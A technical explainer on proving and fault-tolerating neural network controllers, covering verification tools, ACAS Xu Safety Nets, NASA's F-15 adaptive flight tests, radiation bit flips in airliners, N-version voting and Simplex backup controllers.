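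Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, splits the search into cases only when it has to. It searches for a violation and at first treats each neuron's output as a free number. In the example, it might try x = 1 with a = 0 and b = 0, which gives next x = 1.05. But neuron a must output 0.91 at x = 1, and correcting it lowers next x to 0.5495, which removes the violation. The solver might then raise b to 0.83 to restore the violation, but b must be 0 at x = 1. If a neuron keeps needing correction, Reluplex splits the search into one case with that neuron on and another with it off. If no case contains a violation consistent with the neurons' actual outputs, the requirement is proved.

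Many newer tools use branch and bound, which calculates bounds quickly and splits the problem only where they are too loose. In the example, cutting the range of x at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 is enough. Between 0.5 and 1, neuron a outputs at least 0.41, so next x is at most 1.05 − 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.8245. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools are converging on this approach and run it on graphics processors.

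Verification researchers use "complete" in another sense, to describe a verification method. A method is sound if every "safe" verdict it gives is correct, and complete if every "unsafe" verdict is also correct. Methods that only compute quick bounds are sound but not complete.

### Proof around the loop

Reachability analysis repeats the calculation at each step of the control loop. If the example plant starts anywhere between −1 and 1, its deviation is at most 0.5495 after one step, 0.3243 after two and 0.2116 after three. The set of reachable states shrinks towards the interval from −0.099 to 0.099, so the plant never leaves its limits.

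Loose bounds get looser with each step. Without splitting, the calculated bound in the example grows from 1.55 after one step to 2.43 after two, although the true set is shrinking.

For ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues define three sets of states. In the starting states, the intruder has just come within 8,000 feet of the ownship, from any direction. In the forbidden states, it is less than 500 feet away. The encounter ends when the intruder leaves the 8,000-foot circle. Their method tracks which network each advisory selects next, and covers the whole time between commands as well as the moments when the controller takes measurements. To keep the problem manageable, they fix the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and assume that both aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder flies straight. A proof under these assumptions would not cover other speeds or a turning intruder.

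A Lyapunov function can prove stability without following the loop step by step. It is a measure V of how far the plant is from its goal, equal to zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a simple loop like this one, if V falls at every step that starts away from the goal, the plant converges to the goal.

In the example, V can be the size of x. Deviations above 0.099 shrink, so a verifier can prove that V falls for all deviations between 0.1 and 1. If it must also cover the region near zero, it finds a counterexample such as x = 0.05, which grows to 0.0525. Small deviations do grow in this loop, but in general, failure with one choice of V does not prove that a loop is unstable, because another function might work.

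### How far the proofs reach

Kaulen and colleagues describe problems of very different sizes. The number of parameters is the number of weights and offsets in the network.

| Problem | Parameters | What a check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor | 275 | States between two values of a Lyapunov function |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | A whole bounded state space with 2 to 6 variables |
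| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A stated range of encounters |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements as small as 0.01 mm |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of an image |

The problems with larger networks check small changes to particular images, while those that cover whole state spaces use small networks. The table lists the problems the competition set, which the tools did not necessarily solve. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool settled 2,575 checks, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. Checks have also become faster, since the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

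Another limitation of the quadrotor problem is that its plant model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion, so a proof applies to the approximation rather than to the quadrotor.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 closed-loop problems. One tool, CORA, attempted 23 versions of these problems. It proved 14, disproved 7 and left 2 undecided. One of the proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, required shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, so it covers only 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original starting region. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulations appeared stable, but the calculated set of reachable states grew so large that CORA could not prove anything.

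Training a controller on sets of possible states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets.

One of the problems is a simplified system related to ACAS Xu, in which nine small networks advise the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below, and the two are 25 seconds from meeting. They must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. CORA's result depends on how hard the pilot is assumed to accelerate.

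| Initial descent rate | Middle of the allowed accelerations | Worst allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

At the end of the ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting. A violation therefore means they lost vertical separation early, and the networks might still prevent a collision.

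A proof may also fail to hold for the real controller because proofs often treat numbers as exact, while the controller's computer rounds every result. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one machine but satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the requirement. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Some of those answers may have been right, because the tolerance also accepts counterexamples that do not quite break the requirement.

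In ACAS Xu, a rounding difference could change the advisory if the two best scores are almost equal. Engineers can guard against this by proving that the best score leads by more than the largest possible rounding error.

Verification tools can also contain bugs. To catch them, the competition includes 100 artificial problems with known answers. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to produce a proof whenever it reports that a network meets its requirement.

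### Safety Nets

ACAS Xu's tables allow a more direct check. Christensen and colleagues run each trained network on every grid point and store the points it gets wrong, with the correct advisories, in a table of exceptions. In flight, the computer rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks that point up in the exceptions table. If the point is there, the computer issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network on the rounded state.

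The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, no matter how poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for both their simplified systems, horizontal and vertical.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
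| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

When Christensen and colleagues compared designs, the vertical networks made far fewer errors than the horizontal ones, but they did worse in the final system. The comparison used medians and the final figures are averages, so a few poorly trained networks may explain the reversal.

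On a desktop computer, an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the system needs only one per second.

The size reduction is harder to judge. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, which makes the horizontal Safety Net about 860 times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But the simplified systems already have much smaller tables. The horizontal system, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Storing the best advisory for every grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less in each case than the Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB.

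They also warn that the sizes they report do not predict the size of a certified system. A grid covering the full ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in the horizontal system. For 40 networks, a plain list of advisories would take 48 GB. If the networks still got 0.35% of the points wrong, the exceptions would take about 2.2 GB in the compact format. That is much less than 48 GB, but still more than four times the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight management computer.

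The guarantee covers only the grid points. In the horizontal system, the grid angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 30,000 feet, this moves the intruder about 2,400 feet sideways, nearly five times the 500-foot collision radius. The computer then issues the correct advisory for a neighbouring encounter, but the check does not show that this advisory is right for the actual encounter. Some versions of the original system blend the scores of neighbouring grid points instead of rounding, but these Safety Nets cannot because they store only the best advisory.

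An earlier form of Safety Net, published in 2021, did cover the gaps between grid points. It divided them into boxes and used verification tools to check that the advisories the network could give anywhere in each box agreed with the table. Any box without a proof of agreement went into the exceptions table. The check covered only one value of τ and one pair of speeds, which already required 304,000 boxes.

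Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check meets several of EASA's objectives, including a limit on how much worse a network may perform on inputs it was not trained on. The grid contains no such inputs, because the networks train on every point. But the check uses the table as the specification, so a network that passes will reproduce any bad advice in the table. The full ACAS Xu standard combines horizontal with vertical advice and coordinates manoeuvres with the other aircraft. The simplified horizontal table leaves out both features, so comparing a network with it cannot reveal these omissions.

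## Tolerating failed sensors, actuators and computer hardware

A proof that a network gives the right command throughout its domain assumes that the sensors measure correctly, the actuators carry out their commands and the computer makes no arithmetic errors. A system is fault-tolerant if it behaves safely despite any fault on a stated list. The list is part of the claim because an autopilot may tolerate the loss of one altimeter but not of two.

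Fault tolerance differs from reliability and robustness. A reliable altimeter rarely breaks. A robust autopilot flies well when a working altimeter's reading fluctuates by 20 feet, while a fault-tolerant autopilot keeps the aircraft safe after the altimeter has broken.

Spare sensors do not guarantee fault tolerance. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar data centre SIDC, recounts the Australian investigators' findings. One of the aircraft's three air-data units was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the flight computers push the nose down as if the aircraft were stalling. The other two units could not prevent this because a design limitation in the software let this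 pattern through. A claim that a system tolerates one faulty unit therefore has to cover the different ways a unit can malfunction.

### One controller for all faults, or a new one after each

Take again the one-variable plant, and let its actuator weaken until only a fraction g of each command u takes effect:

next x = 1.1x + gu

With the command u = −0.6x, the deviation halves at every step while the actuator is healthy (g = 1). If the actuator drops to a tenth of its strength (g = 0.1), the deviation grows by 4% per step.

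Passive fault tolerance uses one fixed controller that works under every fault on the list. In this example, u = −2x is such a controller. It gives next x = 0.9x when g = 0.1 and next x = −0.9x when g = 1, and the deviation shrinks faster for values of g in between. But it controls the healthy plant poorly, because the deviation now changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 10% per step instead of half.

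Active fault tolerance means detecting the fault and then changing the controller. The computer could use u = −0.6x until it detects the loss of strength and then switch to u = −6x, so that the deviation again halves at each step. This is better in both conditions, but the deviation grows until the computer detects the fault. A false alarm is worse, because using u = −6x on a healthy actuator gives next x = −4.9x, so the deviation grows almost fivefold at every step.

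*Passive Fault-Tolerant Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control* (Grande, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) takes the passive approach for underwater vehicles. An underwater glider may spend months at sea, where barnacles can jam its control surfaces. Operators often switch off its navigation sensors between corrections to save energy, so adding sensors that constantly monitor the actuators is unattractive.

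Their method trains two networks together, a controller and a Lyapunov function V whose value must fall at every moment. Training starts from a small sample of states. A solver then searches all of a bounded region for states where V fails to fall, using the equations of motion for the healthy vehicle and for each fault on the list. Any state it finds is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. If no such state exists, the controller is proven stable.

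Grande and colleagues applied this to three cases: a vehicle that loses a thruster completely, a glider with a jammed stern plane, and a partial loss of actuator strength. In each case the user sets how much performance may degrade. For comparison, they tested a conventional robust controller, which used more energy and commanded more than the actuators could deliver. The proof does not cover unlisted faults.

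Active tolerance can also mean switching to a simpler controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) did this with a pendulum and a small rover in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. When a monitor classifies the system's behaviour as untrustworthy, it replaces the neural controller with a basic backup.

### NASA's F-15 flights

An adaptive controller continually adjusts itself to reduce the errors it measures, so it doesn't need a list of faults or a separate diagnosis. NASA began flying one on a heavily modified F-15 in early 2006, as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System project. In the design described in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007), a conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft respond to the stick like a reference model, a set of equations for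 an aircraft that handles well. Three networks added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. Each was only a weighted sum of its inputs, with six to ten weights and no hidden layers.

Every 0.0125 seconds, a learning rule changed the weights to reduce the gap between the aircraft's behaviour and the model's. Engineers limited the size of the weights. They also gave the learning rule "dead zones" to stop the networks from constantly adapting to trivial errors. These made the rule ignore errors up to 120% of those a healthy aircraft produced in simulated manoeuvres.

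One simulated failure made the test aircraft less stable in pitch. Its canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones, normally moved with the angle of attack. Engineers multiplied that movement by a negative number, so the canards moved the wrong way. Bosworth reports the resulting stability margins in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Converted from decibels, they show how much of its strength the pitch control loop could lose before the aircraft became unstable.

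| Canard multiplier | Margin without adaptation | Margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown |

The networks kept the margin above 40%, while the aircraft without them lost most of its margin. But the weights had not settled when the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre at −1.50. They changed again and made the loop still stronger. This reduced a different margin, the one against responding too strongly to fast movements, and Bosworth warns that the stronger loop could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

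The other simulated failure froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which controls both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With no failure, both rated fine tracking a 2.

| Tail surface frozen at | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
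|---|---|---|---|
| 0° from trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| 0° from trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pitch response generally improved. In pilot A's flight at −2°, adaptation cut the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot said the aircraft felt less sluggish. For pilot B, adaptation introduced a roll oscillation in which pilot and aircraft kept overcorrecting for each other. The comparison is also less clear because the pilots had, without noticing, started to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This left the networks less to improve and may have changed what the networks learned.

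Because the networks were small, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could find the cause of the oscillation. They put the weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a pitch weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch channel. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response but brought back unwanted pitching. Changing a roll weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also restored a normal roll response, with no apparent drawback. The network had not made that change itself because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

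Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper flaw in the networks' inputs, some of which contained the output of the conventional error correction. That output was calculated from the same errors that drove the learning, so the weights on those inputs tended to grow in one direction only. Signals between the networks and the flight computer also arrived 0.05 to 0.06 seconds late. The growing weights and late signals led to oscillation, and the resulting errors made the weights grow faster.

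A mathematical proof for this type of controller guarantees that its errors and weights stay bounded, but a bounded oscillation can still be dangerous. Burken and colleagues removed the input that caused the problem, simplified the dead zones and changed the learning rule. With a control surface frozen, the aircraft flew significantly better with the new version than with the old networks or without adaptation.

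### How compensation hides a fault

Suppose the actuator in the one-variable plant weakens slowly, and an adaptive controller strengthens its commands to match. Small deviations still halve at every step, so monitoring x alone does not reveal the fault. But if the command u cannot exceed 1, the largest possible correction is g. The plant drifts by 0.1x per step on its own, so the controller can recover only from deviations smaller than 10g. That limit is 10 for a healthy actuator, 1 at a tenth of its strength and 0.1 at a hundredth. The fault may go unnoticed until a gust causes a deviation too large for the controller to correct.

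After the controller had rebalanced the F-15, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could not tell from the aircraft's response in formation flight which of three positions the tail was frozen in. But the larger offsets had pushed the working surfaces closer to the ends of their travel, so a full-stick roll was more likely to use up the travel that remained. The networks also had no measurement of the stability margin, and Bosworth notes that they would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had started.

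A monitor can avoid the problem by tracking control effort as well as the plant's behaviour. For example, it could raise an alarm when a control surface sits unusually far from its normal position. Adapted weights are a less reliable indicator. In the destabilised F-15, only one of the four main pitch weights changed clearly in proportion to the size of the failure.

### Do networks degrade gracefully?

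Neural networks have a reputation for degrading gracefully, so that performance declines little by little as neurons fail. The idea is that many neurons share each task. A network without such sharing has no such protection. In the two-neuron controller used earlier,

u = −0.05x − 0.55a + 0.55b

neuron a does nearly all the work when x is above 0.09. If it goes silent, positive deviations grow by 5% per step.

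Now replace a with 100 identical neurons, each with a weight of −0.0055. The intact controller behaves as before. As neurons go silent, the plant, started at x = 1, settles further from zero:

| Silent neurons | Where x settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 0.110 |
| 80 | 0.165 |
| 90 | 0.990 |
| 91 | nowhere, x grows without limit |

The decline is gradual for a long time and then very abrupt. This is another hidden fault, because a controller that has lost half of these neurons appears to work almost normally.

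Simple arithmetic predicts the breaking point. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is at most 0.91, so losing one changes the command by at most 0.0055 × 0.91, or about 0.005. The intact controller always brings the next deviation to 0.5495 or less, which leaves 0.4505 before the plant reaches its limit of 1. Dividing 0.4505 by the effect of one neuron gives 90 tolerable failures. In general:

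tolerable failures = spare margin in the command ÷ (largest weight × largest neuron output)

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derived a bound of this kind for multilayer networks, where the weights of later layers can amplify an error from an earlier one.

The bound holds for silent neurons and for neurons stuck at any value in the normal range. It fails if a broken neuron can output any value. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, and a single neuron stuck at 1,000 would change the command by 5.5. Ordinary training is also not designed to distribute the computation across neurons as evenly as in this example.

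### Radiation and the A320

Computer memory can produce such wild values. A high-energy particle that strikes a chip may change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset or bit flip. The chip is undamaged and works normally afterwards. EASA's *SIB No. 2012-10R1*, a safety bulletin on these effects, warns that maintenance staff may then record "no fault found".

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down without a command from the crew. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people were hurt, according to FlightGlobal's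 *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to act immediately. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 jets were involved. The standard remedy was to revert to the previous version of the computer.

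No one has proved that radiation caused the incident. SIDC reports that Airbus tried many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out all but a bit flip. It adds that there was no solar particle storm that day, which makes a cosmic ray from further away more plausible. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". But it treats the danger as serious, because in the worst case an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

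These computers ran conventional software. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the newer version had a function that the other computers did not cross-check, although Airbus has not confirmed this. Daniels, who has developed flight software, also thinks that bit flips are common at cruising altitude and that most designs tolerate them.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

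Flipping one bit can change a network's weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Computers usually store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The computer subtracts 127 from the number in the exponent bits to get the exponent. For 0.5, which is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, those bits are 01111110, or 126. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, which raises the exponent from −1 to 127 and the weight to 2¹²⁷.

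A single bit flip cannot move a weight stored as an 8-bit integer outside the range that the format can represent. If the integers run from −128 to 127 and each step represents 1/128, that range is within −1 to 1. A weight of 0.5 is stored as 64, and the worst single flip changes the stored value to −64, which represents −0.5.

The original two-neuron controller is small enough to test with every possible bit flip. The table shows what happens when one of the 32 bits in neuron a's weight of −0.55 flips and the plant starts at x = 1.

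| Flipped bit | New weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 23 fraction bits | −0.52 to −0.80 | x settles within 0.1 |
| Lowest exponent bit | −1.1 | x settles within 0.1 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | −0.14 | x settles at 0.141 |
| Any of the next five exponent bits | −0.034 or closer to zero | x leaves its limits |
| Top exponent bit | −1.9 × 10³⁸ | x leaves its limits |
| Sign bit | +0.55 | x leaves its limits |

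Seven of the 32 flips are dangerous. With 8-bit storage, the weight becomes −70/128, and two of its eight flips are dangerous. One makes the weight positive, and the other shrinks it to −0.047, just too weak to stop the deviation from growing. The dangerous share is about the same, 25% against 22%, but the smaller memory has fewer dangerous bits to hit, and no flip produces an enormous command.

This is a harsh test, because one weight produces almost all of the correction. In a network with thousands of weights, most small changes would make little difference, but a weight of 10³⁸ would still overwhelm the others.

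SIDC cites an estimate that bit flips in aircraft memory could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, when radiation at flight altitude was the highest in almost 20 years. At that rate, the ACAS Xu networks' 2.4 MB of weights would have one bit flip about every seven hours in unprotected memory, and one in 32 of these flips would hit the top exponent bit of a weight.

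A 2 GB lookup table would have about 120 bit flips an hour, but each would corrupt only one score in one situation. A corrupted weight in a neural network, however, is used in every calculation the network makes. If it feeds the score for "strong left", the system might recommend that turn in almost every encounter or in almost none. A check on the final output would not detect the error, because "strong left" is a valid advisory.

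### Protecting the weights

A range limit is the simplest defence. If the computer replaces any weight below −1 with −1 and any weight above 1 with 1, the example's weight of −1.9 × 10³⁸ becomes −1, and x settles at 0.095. But the other six dangerous flips leave the weight between −1 and 1, so the limit does not correct them. Range limits on neuron outputs also set the maximum output needed to calculate the bound on tolerable failures.

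Error-correcting memory handles bit flips regardless of the value they produce. It stores extra bits alongside the data and uses them to identify and restore a changed bit. Airliners typically use such memory, according to Daniels, but it does not protect data in the processor's registers and cache, which a neuron's output passes through on its way to the next layer.

Software can also detect and repair corrupted data. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. This method suits a network with fixed weights, because any change to them in flight is an error. Three copies of the ACAS Xu networks would need only about 7 MB. The computer can also recalculate a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compare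 it with the value recorded at installation.

Aircraft mainly defend against these faults by running the same calculation on several computers. With three, a voter accepts the answer that at least two agree on, so if a particle corrupts one computer's answer, the other two outvote it. Voting also protects against errors inside the processor, but not against a mistake learned in training if all three computers run the same network.

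## Tolerating mistakes in the network itself

If three computers run the imperfect one-variable controller, all three give the same weak command near zero, so the voter accepts it. Adding more copies would not correct the error, because they would give the same command.

Redundancy protects against broken hardware because the parts usually fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider independent failure a reasonable assumption for computers with separate housings and power supplies and good shielding, but not for design mistakes. A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason. Defence against such failures is one of the properties in IEC 61508-3, but Zhang and Li found that none of the 83 studies they reviewed focused on it.

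Engineers can tolerate a network's mistakes either by building several different versions of the controller and combining their outputs by vote, or by keeping a simpler, trusted controller ready to take over.

### Several versions that vote

Suppose two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is a time when the system needs a correct answer. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together once in 100 million demands. If the second version fails on 1% of the demands where the first fails, they fail together once in a million demands, 100 times as often.

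Shared failures also reduce the benefit of better training. If two versions fail independently, making each ten times as reliable cuts the rate at which both fail by a factor of 100, to once in 10 billion. If 1% of each version's failures are still shared with the other, the rate falls only by a factor of ten, to once in 10 million.

An overlap of 1% can arise even if the two teams never communicate. If 1% of situations are hard, and each version fails at random in one hard situation out of 100 and never in an easy one, then each fails once in 10,000 demands. Both fail together in 1% × 1% × 1% of demands, or once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee made the general form of this argument for software in the 1980s.

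Two versions of a controller can reveal a disagreement but cannot show which one is right. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. A third version allows a majority vote, though three ACAS Xu networks might still give three different advisories. Averaging the advisories would not help, because a strong left turn and a strong right turn would average to flying straight ahead.

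### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed its own set of 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

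Most of the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed in the same case 1,255 times, when about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. In two cases, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

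In some pairs, every failure of one program was also a failure of the other. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California failed in all of those cases. The Californian program failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed together.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when precision is limited. More than one checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification.

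The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson stress that voting may still be useful, and that their result shows only that voting can be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written. These were ordinary programs in three languages, not trained controllers. At least two of them failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many of the agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

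Voting did reduce failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. However, a single program caused more than half of the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed only about 173 times, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad version. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

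### Why tests cannot establish independence

Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to count the joint failures. A safety case for an airliner would have to confirm independence at far lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can do this.

Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the failures of three versions on the same input. A majority vote fails if at least two versions fail:

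P(vote fails) = P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃)

If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, each of the first three terms is 10⁻¹², and the vote fails about 3 times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, the three versions could fail together as often as roughly once in 100 hours, by Butler and Finelli's estimate.

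Each of the first three terms is at most the failure probability of the whole system. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair of versions must also fail together less often than that. Measuring such a low rate directly is as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system, and would take far longer than anyone can test.

Butler and Finelli also show how a long test can mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would then predict a joint failure of any two once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million hours. A century-long test would still have more than a 90% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

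Experiments can therefore refute independence but not confirm it at the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli think it possible, but unlikely, that someone will find a way to calculate the system's failure rate from quantities that are practical to measure.

### How often trained networks err together

Measurements on trained networks come from systems that fail much more often, and they show large overlaps in errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. For every pair, they report how often both detectors were wrong about an object and how often at least one was. Half the sum of these two figures is the pair's average error rate. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the rate at which both were wrong could not exceed the square of that average.

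| Pair of detectors | Average error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | at most 3.9% | 36% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | at most 3.4% | 52% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | at most 3.6% | 77% |

The first and last rows are the extremes among all 21 pairs. Even the most dissimilar detectors shared more than a third of their errors, compared with the 1% in the earlier arithmetic. Some of the overlap comes from objects that no detector could find. All the images come from one simulated town, and results at an error rate of one in five are weak evidence about a system that fails once in 10,000 demands.

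Adding detectors to the vote did not always improve accuracy. Nagao and Machida scored the detectors on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588. A vote among four detectors, which kept every object that at least half of them found, scored 0.609. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559.

Copies of one network can compensate for some of each other's mistakes if they receive different inputs. All five results were wrong for 9.7% of objects when one detector processed images from five cameras 30 cm apart, and for 4.4% when five different detectors processed a single image.

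Combining networks of different designs helps more than combining copies of one design, but it does not help with tasks that are too hard for all of them. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same data and found that errors correlated most strongly between similar designs. Their samples were small, and they had not tuned the models for accuracy. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compares eight trained robot controllers and an agent based on a language model on 26 simulated tasks. All nine failed every attempt at one of the longest tasks, which involves handling bottles, so no vote among them could have succeeded.

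*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate or capable. Language models are very different from small controllers, but if controllers behave the same way, the 1% overlap in mistakes will not stay constant as training improves, and the benefit will be smaller than the earlier calculation suggests.

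For ACAS Xu, the different versions would all learn from the same table and might share the weakness on turns that Boniol and colleagues found. Their comparison cannot show how often two networks trained for the same job miss the same turn, because it included only one network for each job. The Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues store the table's answer at every grid point where the network is wrong, so at those points they do not rely on different networks making different mistakes.

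### A trusted backup

Run-time assurance assumes the network will sometimes be wrong. A monitor switches control from the untrusted network to a simpler, trusted controller when safety is at risk. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s.

A backup controller's recoverable region is a set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the backup is in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision only if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. The states that meet this condition are the backup's recoverable region.

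Suppose the rover drives at 3 metres per second, can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and runs its control loop ten times a second. It needs 1.5 metres to stop and travels 0.3 metres between one cycle and the next. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the rover carries out the network's command.
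4. If it is not, the backup takes over immediately.

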